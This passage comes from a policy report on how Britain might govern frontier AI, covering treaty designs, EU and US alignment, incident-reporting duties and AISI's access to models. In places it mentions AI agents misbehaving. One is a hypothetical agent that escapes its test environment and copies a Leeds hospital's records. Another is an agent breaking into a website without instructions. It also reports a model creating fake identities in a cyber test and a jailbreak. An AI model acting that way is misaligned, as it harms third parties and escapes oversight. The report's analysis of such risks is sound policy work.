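The convention's progress also supports the objection that treaties are slow. It makes few demands on companies, yet it is still not in force more than four years after negotiations began in 2022. Ministers adopted the text in May 2024. According to the Council of Europe, it had 21 signatories by June 2026, including every G7 member, but only the EU had ratified it, on 15 May 2026. The convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from the Council's member states, and would take effect about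 three months after the fifth. The EU is not a member state, so those three must still come from countries such as Britain.

### What Britain could do under each design

| Design | What Britain could contribute | What would limit it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inspection agency | A draft of the inspection rules, money, a headquarters, and AISI staff to train inspectors or serve as inspectors | An agency without American and Chinese members would inspect few frontier developers |
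| Jurisdictional certification | AISI's tests as a basis for minimum standards, and help for countries setting up regulators | Britain has no law that would let a regulator apply the standards to frontier developers |
| Joint laboratory | A site, research funding and safety researchers | Companies could refuse access to their models |
| Cap on training | A venue for talks, technical staff, and an early register of Britain's own chip clusters | American and Chinese inspectors would decide on training runs, and Britain would have no seat on the first Council |

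Britain could contribute most to a certification system or a joint laboratory, because either could start with a small group and neither reserves the main decisions for the two superpowers. But certification would require Britain to change how it regulates AI. On 28 September 2026 Lord Wood of Anfield told the Lords that existing regulators oversee most AI systems at the point of use, according to UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). That would probably be inadequate under a system that judged how a state supervises developers.

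Asked about talks with other governments on an international approach to regulating superintelligence, Lord Wood described AISI's cooperation with its counterparts and Britain's role in the Network, but did not mention a treaty. More than 70 MPs and peers had asked Burnham on 11 September to support Sobel's bill and use the G20 presidency to pursue an international agreement. The government said the bill was not the right approach, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026). The bill was due for its second reading on 13 November, and *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* (Mondaq) described it as unlikely to get much further without government support. Sobel himself wrote in PoliticsHome that the bill might not deliver an international agreement on its own.

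The government could support work on a treaty without supporting a ban. For example, it could pay lawyers and engineers to draft an inspection agreement, and invite American and Chinese experts to comment before any government had to take a position. If a serious accident persuaded the American and Chinese governments to seek a treaty, negotiators would have a text to start from.

Britain could also ratify the Council of Europe convention. That would do little to make frontier models safer, but it would supply one of the three ratifications still needed from member states. It would also help Britain ask other countries to accept a more demanding treaty.

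## The case for following a larger jurisdiction or legislating at home first

Under every plan so far, Britain would design rules or host talks and hope other countries joined. Sceptics think Britain would gain more from rules that somebody can already enforce. Some would follow the United States, where most frontier developers are based, and others would follow the European Union, which has binding law. Another group wants Parliament to legislate and Britain to build up its own technology before ministers ask anything of other governments.

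### Following the United States

The American government is best placed to stop the release of most frontier models, so a separate British rule would come late and add paperwork. But a British tester who helped write the American tests would have some influence over every model tested with them. Demis Hassabis, whose company Google DeepMind is based in London, called in July 2026 for a global framework for testing frontier models under American leadership, according to ITPro's *Reports*.

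The two governments set out some of this relationship in the Technology Prosperity Deal, a memorandum of understanding signed in September 2025 during President Trump's state visit. It covers AI, nuclear energy and quantum technology, and describes what the two sides "intend" to do. On AI, they intend to run joint research programmes in fields such as biotechnology, help researchers get computing power, promote exports of American and British chips, data centres and models, and advance "pro-innovation AI policy frameworks". AISI and its American counterpart would develop best practice in measurement, study the most advanced models and exchange staff. The AI section gives neither government a right to test a model before release and puts no duties on companies.

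The US suspended the deal within three months. Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science office, said Britain would first have to make "substantial progress" in trade talks, according to TRT World's *UK seeks swift talks after US pauses tech cooperation deal*. The article also reported American frustration with British rules on food and industrial goods. Work cautiously resumed in February 2026 with a fusion summit and talks on civil nuclear power, according to CNA's *US-UK tech deal cautiously restarts with focus on nuclear projects, FT reports*. The Financial Times' sources said the AI and quantum parts were not progressing, according to the Russian agency RIA Novosti.

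*The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions* (Kirkwood, 2026) reports that the revival was still only partial in late October. Technology companies had announced £31 billion of investment alongside the deal, mostly in AI infrastructure, but some of those pledges had since collapsed. The two governments were also still arguing about online safety rules and Britain's Digital Services Tax, a 2% tax on the revenue that large search engines, social media services and online marketplaces earn from British users. Trump has threatened 100% tariffs on countries that introduce such taxes. Burnham's government says it will discuss the tax, though Politico reported that it wants a global replacement in place before giving up the tax.

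None of these disputes is about frontier AI. The United States suspended the deal over trade even though Britain had already refused to sign the Paris summit statement and taken "safety" out of its institute's name, both of which suited Washington. If Britain copied American AI policy, cooperation could still depend on unrelated disputes between the two countries.

Supporters of alignment can reply that the practical work continued. The two institutes were still testing models together in July 2026, and in September Burnham announced the partnership on critical infrastructure. But that partnership is for defending power stations and networks, and Britain could presumably continue it whatever law it passed for developers, unless Washington decided to link the two.

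A bigger problem is that there is little US federal regulation to follow. When the leading AI companies went to the White House in August 2026 to discuss new safeguards, ITPro expected the results to be voluntary. The American-drafted Carolina Principles also favour light regulation. Following the US would therefore mostly mean not legislating, and changing course whenever the White House did. This position is defensible for anyone who thinks that premature rules are the greater danger. But it would leave the safeguards to the companies and the timing of any regulation to the US president, which is a problem for anyone worried about a model escaping its developer's control.

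### Following the European Union

The EU's AI Act applies to companies that put a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are based. Since August 2025, developers of new models have had to keep technical documentation, give information to businesses that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Act relaxes some of these duties for open-weight models.

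The Act places more obligations on developers of models with "systemic risk", roughly those capable enough to do large-scale harm across the EU. It presumes that a model is in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then notify the European Commission within two weeks, and can argue that the model doesn't belong in the class. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold, and may need to do so more often as improved training methods reduce the computation that capable models require. DeepSeek-V3, for example, was trained with less than a third of the threshold amount.

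Article 55 requires these developers to test their models, including by trying to make them misbehave, and to assess and reduce the risks. They must also protect the models and their infrastructure from attack and report serious incidents promptly. In TechRadar's *Why kill switches won’t contain AI incidents*, an executive at a data company approves of this emphasis on continuous testing and monitoring over a single emergency switch.

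The Act leaves most of the detail to a code of practice that the Commission published in July 2025. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and the last applies only to models with systemic risk. Companies choose whether to sign. A signatory can use the code to show that it complies with the Act, while a company that refuses, as Meta did in 2025, must show compliance some other way.

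For the first year the Commission could do little to a developer that ignored these rules. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and order a developer to reduce a risk. If necessary it can restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the EU market. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. AISI has none of these powers. Developers whose models were on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

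Britain cannot vote on the Act or share in the Commission's powers, but it could borrow a good deal.

| Approach | What Britain could do | What it would gain or give up |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adopt | Copy the duties for systemic-risk models into British law | Familiar obligations for developers, but Parliament would have to keep up with EU changes or let the two laws drift apart |
| Adopt in part | Require developers to send AISI the safety documents they prepare for Brussels | A right to information that AISI now gets only by agreement, at little cost to companies |
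| Recognise | Treat compliance with the EU code as meeting a future British duty | Less duplication, but reliance on the Commission to notice failures |
| Influence | Help write European standards through BSI, and compare test methods with EU officials | A say in the technical detail, without a vote |

Adopting only part of the EU's rules seems to offer the UK the most benefit for the effort. Companies will usually sell the same model in the UK as in the EU, so British users already benefit from changes that developers make to comply with EU law. But developers' confidential reports go to the European Commission, and the UK has no right to see them.

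The Council of the European Union's *Joint Statement of the European Union and the United Kingdom* (2026), agreed by British and EU leaders in Brussels on 20 November 2026, opened a route to closer work on AI. According to techUK's *What does the EU-UK Summit Joint Statement mean for tech?*, it promises a Digital Partnership in areas that "could cover" AI security and safety, and the industry group expects the partnership to start early in 2027. The statement goes further on supply chains. Where the two sides agree to cooperate on one, Britain would ensure outcomes consistent with EU measures. The supply chains covered include emerging technologies, so ministers have already accepted a form of rule-following in an area close to AI.

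The same summit gives Washington more to complain about. *Trump trade envoy claims London is choosing 'Brussels over America'* (Euronews, 2026) reported the envoy's accusation in September, well before the leaders met. Adopting EU safety rules also wouldn't guarantee British companies access to the EU market. techUK claims that the proposed Cloud and AI Development Act, which is meant to reduce Europe's dependence on foreign suppliers, could eliminate nearly half of Britain's projected growth over five years. techUK is a lobby group and its estimate is startlingly large, but the worry about exclusion is reasonable.

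The AI Act is also poorly suited to what Burnham says he fears most, AI that builds its own successors inside a company. The Act's duties depend on a model reaching the EU market, so a developer that kept a powerful model for its own research might escape them. A British copy would have the same gap unless Parliament closed it.

### Legislating at home

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding regulation for the few companies developing the most powerful models. City AM's *Kendall faces tough test to rescue UK’s broken AI policy* reported in September 2025 that the government had published neither a bill nor a consultation. By December 2026 there was still no government bill on frontier AI.

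On 14 September 2026 Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator. Because the committee is concerned with human rights more broadly than the danger from frontier models, its bill would also have to cover ordinary uses of AI by employers and public bodies. That could win the bill more support, but it would also give Parliament much more to argue about. The public seems willing to accept regulation. City AM cites YouGov polling in which nearly four in five people wanted an AI regulator and 90% wanted developers to obtain approval before training frontier models, although support for regulation often falls once people hear what it costs.

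One reason to legislate at home first is speed. In criticising the Call for Control, Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch said he wanted governments to enforce existing laws instead of waiting years for a global agreement. The same objection applies to a Manchester Compact that leaders will not sign until November 2027 and that may contain no obligations even then.

Britain already has laws it could use. ITPro reported that the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, had told Reuters it was monitoring the hacking incidents involving OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, but ITPro saw no sign of a crackdown. The Computer Misuse Act 1990 is harder to apply because its main offence requires a person who intended to gain access, and it is hard to say who that is when an agent breaks into a website without instructions. Enforcing existing laws would answer part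 of Spielkamp's objection, but answering the rest would require new ones.

Legislating at home first would also make Britain more credible. No British law requires developers to accept the independent checks that Burnham wants from the G20, so an American or Indian negotiator could fairly ask why Britain is asking others for a promise it hasn't made itself.

Peers have tried to fill the gap through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which is mainly about essential services. According to Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*, Lord Tarassenko proposed amendments on statutory powers for AISI, and Lord Birt proposed an Office for Cyber Resilience that could recommend bringing new sectors under the rules. The government rejected the single-regulator model. With statutory powers, AISI could insist on access to models that companies would rather withhold, but developers' engineers might give it less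 informal help than they do now.

### The argument for sovereign capability

A law gives ministers less control if the country depends on foreign companies for the technology. Narayan, the AI minister, argued in a speech in October 2026 that much of the technology that will shape Britain's economy and security comes from abroad. If the state cannot control it, he said, "neither can the people that it represents" (ITPro, *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*). Liz Kendall made a similar point as technology secretary in April, when she announced a plan for British AI hardware (Caithness Business, *Britain must secure greater control and leverage over AI*, 2026).

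The strongest form of this argument is about bargaining. Countries that supply something others need can attach conditions to it, which countries that only buy must accept or go without. On this view, an early treaty would mostly reflect Britain's weak bargaining position, and the government should spend the next few years acquiring chips, computing power and companies that other countries need.

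"Sovereign" can mean having a British frontier model, which would be extremely expensive, or having a supply of specialised chips, computing for AISI's own tests and secure systems for government, which would cost much less. Ministers are putting some money into the cheaper kind. 10 Downing Street says the November Budget added £500 million for testing frontier AI, cyber defence and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils.

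Hosting foreign companies' machines is a poor substitute. TechRadar points out that a business can move its AI work to a data centre in Frankfurt and still rely on a model, login system or monitoring service elsewhere. The same is true in Britain, where American companies made most of the large investment pledges that accompanied the Technology Prosperity Deal. Even AI for national defence can deepen dependence. In two government pilots, AI helped find and address 1,352 vulnerabilities across 18 departments (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*). Departments that relied on American models would lose this benefit if access ended.

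Some national investments would also help an international agreement. According to Narayan's statement, the government will explore how British hardware expertise could help outsiders check developers' claims about how they build and run AI systems. If that work produced a reliable device, a treaty could use it, whereas subsidies for a British model company would mainly give ministers another developer to protect. The case for sovereign capability is therefore strongest for testing and verification, and weakest as a reason to postpone talks until Britain has its own frontier company.

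### Why ministers want agreement first

The government wants international agreement before a dedicated AI law mainly because British restrictions do not stop people abroad, the same reason it gave against the "kill switch". A demanding British law would also annoy Washington and might lead developers to release products later in Britain. Ministers might then have to amend it as soon as the G20 agreed on something different.

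Ministers have kept open the option of legislating at home. In August 2026 Narayan said the government would look at regulation to require testing before release if that became the right way to keep people safe. Asked in October whether domestic safeguards were futile without the United States, he called them "an important part of the toolkit" and said Britain would go further than its allies where necessary, according to LBC's *AI breach of UK cyber defences ‘likely, if not inevitable’, minister warns*. On the same day, the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) quoted him promising to "legislate wherever necessary".

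The plans behind that promise were tentative. The government would consider stronger protections in the cyber bill and look at how operators or developers might report serious incidents and near misses. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI and society, told ITPro that the announcement contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers.

The government's case for waiting is reasonable for a licensing system, which would be expensive to build and would work much better if the United States had one too. The case is weaker for measures that are useful even if Britain acts alone. Incident reporting is the clearest example, because British officials can act on a report whether or not France or Japan receives one.

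### One duty at home and abroad

Suppose an American company is testing an AI agent in California. The agent gets out of the test environment, finds a weakness in a Leeds hospital's computers and copies its appointment records. Under the cyber bill, the hospital would have to report a serious attack within 24 hours, but it could report only that somebody had taken the records. The developer would have the logs showing how the agent got out, and might learn of the escape days before the hospital noticed anything.

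On 19 October 2026 the government tabled an amendment to help it learn how AI cyber incidents occur, with secondary legislation and consultation to follow, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Miller's *Cyber security* describes the resulting clause as letting the government gather information when an incident results from a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent. That might cover the Leeds incident, but when Chi Onwurah asked in the Commons for an example of what the clause would capture, the minister said he might have to write to her. If the hospital's defences had stopped the agent, any report would have been voluntary.

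Parliament could go further and require any developer that supplies frontier models in Britain to report when one of its agents enters, or tries to enter, a British system without permission. AISI would then hear from the company as well as the victim, and could warn other hospitals before the agent or a copy reached them. Britain would also arrive in Manchester with a definition of an incident, which the openness guardrail lacks, and officials would have tested it on real cases. Other governments could adopt that definition or at least learn from its flaws, and companies already reporting in Britain would find it harder to argue that reporting was impractical.

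The duty could also be a hindrance, because several existing and forthcoming reporting rules differ on who reports and when.

| Rule | Who reports | First deadline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | Essential services and other organisations in scope | 24 hours for a serious attack |
| UK financial rules, from March 2027 | Banks, payment companies and other financial firms | Generally 24 hours after deciding that an incident meets a threshold; 4 hours after detection for payment companies |
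| EU Cyber Resilience Act, since September 2026 | Manufacturers of digital products | 24 hours after becoming aware of the problem |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose models | Signatories with systemic-risk models | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

The financial deadlines come from Mondaq's *New Cyber Incident Reporting Rules For UK Regulated Financial Institutions*, and those for manufacturers from Mondaq's *Two-Minute Recap IT Law Matters Around The Globe*. If the agent had also entered a payment company and disrupted a service in Germany, several organisations could have had to report the same event under different definitions while still trying to stop it. A British duty with its own form and deadline would add another report. If each G20 member then defended the form it had just introduced, a common form would be harder to agree in 2027 than if nobody had legislated.

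Sharing the report would be difficult too. Telecompaper reports that the government also planned to restrict international information sharing under the bill to the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes intelligence partners. That restriction is sensible for a report describing an unrepaired weakness, but it would exclude 12 of the 19 countries in the G20, including China, India and Japan, and four founding members of the Network (Japan, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea). Britain would be asking for openness among countries to which it could not legally send the full reports.

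The reporting rule could also cause a trade dispute. Nearly all the companies that had to report would be American, and Kirkwood notes that the Trump administration has threatened tariffs in response to regulations it thinks "discriminate" against American firms. Britain could answer that the rule applied equally to Google DeepMind and to any Chinese developer selling in Britain. It is hard to predict whether that would satisfy the administration, given what happened over food and tax.

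Parliament can avoid most of the technical problems by putting only the basic duty in the Act. Ministers could set the definition, form and deadlines in secondary legislation and revise them after Manchester without a new bill. In the meantime, they could accept a copy of the report a developer sends to Brussels, and let officials share a summary, without technical details, with governments not on the bill's list. This would give Britain information sooner and let ministers adopt a G20 definition later. The duty would still not cover a developer that sold nothing in Britain, even if its agent was the one in the hospital's computers.

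## How much leverage the UK has

A British reporting duty would fall mainly on American companies, so its success would depend on whether they could ignore Britain without losing much. Leverage is the ability to impose a significant loss on those who refuse. How much leverage something gives Britain depends on what a developer or a larger state would lose if Britain withdrew it, and how quickly they could replace it. Ministers must also be able to carry out the threat without hurting Britain more than the other side.

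Leverage is narrower than influence, since a developer may fix a weakness that AISI has found without anyone threatening it.

### What others would lose

| British asset | What others would lose without it | Time to replace it | Could ministers withdraw it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AISI's expertise (about $80 million a year) | Developers would lose skilled outside testing at public expense, and Washington a better-funded second opinion | Perhaps a year or two | Yes, at once |
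| Google DeepMind's London base | Google would lose researchers who refused to move | Years for the laboratory, much less for one project | No, though Parliament could regulate the work done there |
| The British market (about 3% of the world economy) | Developers would lose a modest share of their sales | Probably about a year, while demand is growing fast | Yes, with a new law |
| Chip design and research talent (£1.1 billion hardware plan) | Foreign companies would lose some designs, staff and possible suppliers | Years for the best teams | Only partly, because people can emigrate and foreigners own some of the companies |
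| Intelligence ties | The United States would lose British intelligence and analysis | Years | Yes, but Britain would lose at least as much |
| Seats in the G7, G20 and UN Security Council | Others would lose a vote they sometimes need | No replacement for a permanent Council seat | Yes, but mainly to block things |
| Record as a convener | Other governments would lose an experienced host | Months for a summit, longer for a scientific report | Yes |

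The times are rough judgements, and nobody has published figures for most of these losses. AISI's funding is the easiest to measure. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) put the institute's government backing at £360 million. This is presumably a total for several years, because AP's comparison with the American institute implies the much smaller annual figure in the table.

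The US government could easily find another $70 million a year, but replacing AISI's staff would take longer. AISI published its findings on Anthropic's first Mythos model six days after the company announced it, when AISI was the only government body outside the United States with access. Developers have their own safety teams, but according to The Star, outside researchers regularly find dangerous gaps in those teams' work. If AISI stopped testing a company's models, the company would therefore miss some weaknesses until it hired other testers or an attacker found them. This gives the UK moderate leverage, but to use it AISI would have to stop testing, which is its main job.

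Market size looks more promising because ministers could restrict sales without closing anything of their own. An earlier estimate in The Business Times ranked Britain's AI market third in the world. But in June 2026 the American developer Anthropic temporarily stopped all sales of its two newest models after an order from the US government, even though its foreign customers wanted them. A threat to close the British market would be much weaker than that order, and would probably work only if the US government did not oppose the UK's demand.

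Britain has a different kind of leverage over Google DeepMind, because British law applies to people who work in London, whoever owns their employer. Google has owned DeepMind since 2014, and The Indian Express describes Britain as not being home to any major AI developer, which is fair if judged by ownership. Parliament could still require DeepMind's London staff to report dangerous test results, for example, even if Google sold nothing in Britain. Google could respond by moving a project to California, where it already has researchers and computers. Britain would therefore have the most leverage when following a rule was less trouble than moving.

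### Chips, spies and seats

*Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy* (Cavanaugh and Singer, 2026) suggests that young AI infrastructure companies such as Fractile and OLIX could give Britain something to offer the United States and China in return for their technology. Public money has already backed some companies of this kind. The government plans to spend £1.6 billion on sovereign AI, including the hardware plan.

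This would become leverage only if one of the companies made something that American developers needed and could not buy elsewhere. That could happen, but not soon. Cavanaugh and Singer themselves report that British industrial electricity costs three times as much as American, and that some data-centre projects face a fifteen-year wait for a grid connection. A foreign buyer might also acquire a successful company. Arm, the Cambridge firm whose processor designs are in most smartphones, belongs mainly to Japan's SoftBank.

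By one count, more than 12,500 people work in Britain's AI assurance industry, which checks whether AI systems work as their owners claim. The industry creates jobs and gives AISI a pool of people to hire from. But probably few of them could test a frontier model for biological misuse, and the government could hardly order these private firms to stop serving their customers.

Chatham House's *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026) suggests health data as another potentially decisive asset. Foreign companies would struggle to find records comparable to those of a health service that treats nearly the whole population. But the data sit in fragmented systems, and the public distrusts plans to share them. Britain has not yet managed to offer the data, so it cannot gain much by threatening to withhold them.

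Of everything the UK could withhold, the US would miss intelligence cooperation most. British and American agencies have worked together for decades, and no other country could quickly supply the same sources, staff and trust. But a prime minister who cut off intelligence about terrorism to get permission to test an AI model would lose American intelligence in return, so the threat is not credible, however much it would hurt the US. The relationship is still useful because officials who already exchange secrets can more easily discuss a dangerous model.

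It is similarly hard for Britain to get what it wants through its seats in international bodies. As a permanent member of the Security Council, it can veto a resolution, and nobody can remove that power without its consent. The veto would matter if the Council had to approve sanctions under an AI treaty, but Britain could not use it to make Anthropic submit a model. In the G7 and G20, Britain can delay a text but cannot make anyone accept one.

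The UK would be easiest to replace as a summit host, since several other countries have already held summits. Replacing AISI as secretariat of the International AI Safety Report would be harder, because another government might need a year or more to recruit a team that the US and China would both tolerate.

### What Britain would lose

If the US government cut Britain off from American models, government departments and companies could switch to open-weight models, which were four to seven months behind closed ones on cyber tasks in AISI's July comparison. That gap would be tolerable for writing letters but could be dangerous when defending a power station against someone with a newer model. Many of the best replacements are Chinese, so ministers would have security concerns about those too.

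*What Anthropic's model shutdown means for AI law and contracts* in Solicitors Journal (2026) gives some reason to think American control of frontier models will weaken. In the 1990s the US government tried to restrict exports of strong encryption and failed, because the software became freely available everywhere. Frontier models are easier to control for now, because companies run them as online services that they can switch off, and a thief would usually need a large data centre to run a stolen copy. As open models improve, being cut off from frontier models would do less harm.

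### The export controls of June 2026

On 12 June 2026 Anthropic disabled Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for customers worldwide. Mythos 5 was its most advanced model and was particularly strong in cyber work, while Fable 5 was a more restricted, general-purpose version. According to Solicitors Journal, the US government had reportedly told the company to limit both to American nationals, which would have excluded Anthropic's foreign employees as well as its foreign customers.

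Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, traces the Department of Commerce's order to a researcher at Amazon, who told officials through the company's chief executive about a jailbreak in Fable 5 that might have enabled cyberattacks. The order imposed export controls, which governments normally use to regulate goods, software and technical information that cross a border. Anthropic replied that the jailbreak also affected models that had been on sale for months.

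The order's legal basis was unclear. Reddie notes that the models stayed in the United States while foreigners used them over the internet, so it is hard to say what anyone had exported. A company could perhaps have challenged the order in court, but Anthropic complied first, so the government got what it wanted whether or not the order was lawful.

It also had very little time. In a Lords debate on 16 June, a speaker claimed that President Trump had given the company less than 90 minutes to act. The minister said AISI was one of only a handful of organisations that had access to both models before their release. This access let AISI look for risks in advance, but it could not protect British customers who had started to rely on the models.

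By then cybersecurity experts were urging Washington to lift the ban (Poireault, 2026). On 26 June news emerged that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had told Anthropic it no longer needed a licence to give Mythos 5 to a list of trusted partners, mainly large American companies and government agencies. Chatham House reports that the United States also placed temporary limits on OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

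### Mythos 5.1 and the White House request

British officials took the warning seriously. The Financial Times reported in August that the Cabinet Office had ordered an urgent assessment of the risk of losing access to the latest models, according to Minval Politika's Russian-language article *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*.

Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without first giving it to AISI for testing. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* said this was the first time AISI had not tested an Anthropic model before release. A year earlier, Anthropic had described giving government researchers its systems at several stages of development, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*.

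AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, confirmed the gap in a letter to Liam Byrne, chair of the Commons Business and Trade Committee. He wrote that Anthropic had made clear "that no organisations outside of the US had access to the model", as quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. He added that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, so it had not lost access to every American developer's models.

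On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*. A senior American official said Washington wanted to make sure its own systems were secure before sharing the models with partners, and that this had been its policy for every new frontier model. On this account the request would only delay AISI's access, but even a short delay could leave AISI too little time to test a model before its release.

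A British official confirmed Politico's report to Bloomberg, whose story Business Standard ran as *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. OpenAI declined to comment. The British government publicly neither confirmed nor denied the request, and said AISI was still working closely with both companies and the US government.

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the Trump administration had reversed its decision. The next day Narayan, the AI minister, said Britain had been working with Washington "to retain access" to the most powerful models before release, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. He confirmed that AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

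### What is still unconfirmed

Nobody has publicly established why AISI did not get access to Mythos 5.1. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* blamed the White House request, which is plausible because Anthropic said at the launch that it was coordinating with the US government to widen access in the US and abroad. But Anthropic did not say that Washington had told it to exclude AISI, and some British officials only suspected that it had. Another possible motive is irritation at AISI's July findings about Mythos 5, which had created fake identities during a cyber test. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Withholds Mythos 5.1 From UK Agency* (2026) noted that Anthropic had not linked the decision to those findings, and there is no public evidence of a link.

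The October reversal is even less certain. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) relied on the Telegraph, and representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic had not responded to questions. Neither government appears to have published any terms. Narayan spoke on the record, but the only model he named was Google's, while the reported request had gone to OpenAI and Anthropic. Google had also let AISI test Gemini 3 before its release in 2025, so its cooperation in October did not prove that the other two companies had resumed theirs.

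Outsiders cannot easily fill these gaps, because the government said in January that it gives no running commentary on which models AISI is testing. Ministers never confirmed that AISI had lost access more widely, which may be why Narayan spoke of retaining access.

### Was access a favour or a fair exchange?

On a pessimistic reading, AISI can test American models only while the US government allows it. The White House was able to interrupt the arrangement with a request to two companies, which then had to choose between AISI and displeasing their own government. The two governments' 2024 agreement on sharing access did not prevent the request. Narayan came close to this view when he said that a country "reliant on someone else's technology" has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

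The weakness was visible before Trump returned to office. In May 2024 a Commons committee expressed "major concern" that the institute could not access developers' future models, according to Research Professional News.

The speed of the reversal supports a more optimistic reading of the UK's leverage. The White House gave way within 17 days of Politico's report, on a policy that one of its officials had said applied to every new frontier model. The US institute has a small budget and may welcome help. American companies also benefit when testers with access to state expertise find a weakness before their customers do. US officials and companies would have had little reason to listen to Narayan if AISI were useless to them.

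It is unclear, however, whether they listened because they needed AISI. The Telegraph credited Narayan's lobbying, while Narayan credited a recent summit with King Charles III for bringing ministers and technology executives together. Both explanations suggest that diplomacy worked, but neither shows what the Americans feared losing. The Straits Times described a general softening of Trump's position and reported that his AI task force had told developers on 9 October that they must report security incidents. Washington's concern about British testers may simply have eased as it became more worried about AI.

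The pessimistic reading fits the evidence better. The US government restricted access twice in four months, with little notice in June and no published rules in September. The optimistic reading rests on one reversal, which has several possible explanations. But the two readings are partly compatible. Washington may value AISI's work enough to allow it in ordinary times but not enough to let it interfere with American security policy.

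### Evidence that would settle it

A legal right of access would be the clearest sign that Britain no longer depended on voluntary access. Parliament could require pre-release testing of any frontier model sold in Britain. That would help with a reluctant developer, but the US government could still order the company not to comply, and Anthropic's behaviour in June suggests that it would obey the US. To remove that doubt, the US would have to promise in a binding agreement not to block AISI's access, or at least to give notice and reasons when it did.

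It would also be good evidence of leverage if a developer faced consequences for refusing to let AISI test a model. Anthropic seems to have suffered very little for leaving AISI out of the testing of Mythos 5.1. The launch went ahead, and the Cabinet Office responded by praising its collaboration with the company. Next time, British departments could stop buying the developer's products until AISI had tested the model, or foreign buyers could ask why the usual British assessment was missing. If the developer then changed its mind, AISI's approval would clearly be worth something to it.

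Another test of the UK's leverage is whether AISI ever receives Mythos 5.1 itself, since access to a model that Washington has chosen to restrict is harder to get than access to one that Google is about to sell widely. A stronger test is whether AISI has access during the next trade dispute, because the United States has already suspended technology cooperation over trade.

Ministers could put more pressure on developers that refuse testing without waiting for a law. After each major release, AISI could publish whether it had tested the model beforehand, whether it had asked to, and how many days it had been given. Customers and other governments would then learn about missing tests from AISI instead of from leaks. Some developers might share less in protest, and the White House might dislike having its requests made public. But if developers stopped cooperating because AISI published this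 information, that would show that Britain has less leverage than its ministers suggest.

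## Whether promises without legal force change behaviour

Any agreement G20 leaders sign in Manchester will probably be non-binding, so its effect will depend largely on whether governments and companies keep promises that no court can enforce. AI companies have made several since 2023, and outsiders have begun to check whether they are keeping them. Financial regulators have relied on such promises for decades, and have sometimes got countries to rewrite their laws.

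### What companies promised in Seoul

On 21 May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Four more joined later. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the text, in which each company promises to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit in February 2025. The framework would explain how the company would manage severe risks from its models.

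The framework had to set thresholds at which a risk would become intolerable unless the company reduced it. For example, a company might set a threshold at the point where a model could guide a novice through making a biological weapon. It would test how close its models were to that point, describe the safeguards it would add, and say what it would do if those safeguards weren't enough. "In the extreme", it would not develop or deploy the model. The companies also promised to explain what part, if any, governments and other outsiders played in assessing their models.

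These terms left companies a lot of freedom. Each company chose its own thresholds, could withhold sensitive commercial information, and could change its approach later if it publicly explained why. Nobody was responsible for checking whether companies kept their promises.

### Who published a framework

Seven signatories had no framework shortly after the deadline, according to *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models. They were 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, Nvidia, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. By December 2025 Nvidia had published a framework, and METR still listed the other six as having none.

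Twelve of the 20 companies had therefore done what they promised, some of them late. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) points out that the other eight included all three Chinese signatories. Of the twelve, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had frameworks before Seoul, and the other nine published theirs afterwards. The promise probably contributed to this, although companies could also see that the EU was about to require similar documents.

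The frameworks commit companies to rather little. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored all 12 on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came top with 34%, Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so an impossible standard does not fully explain the low scores.

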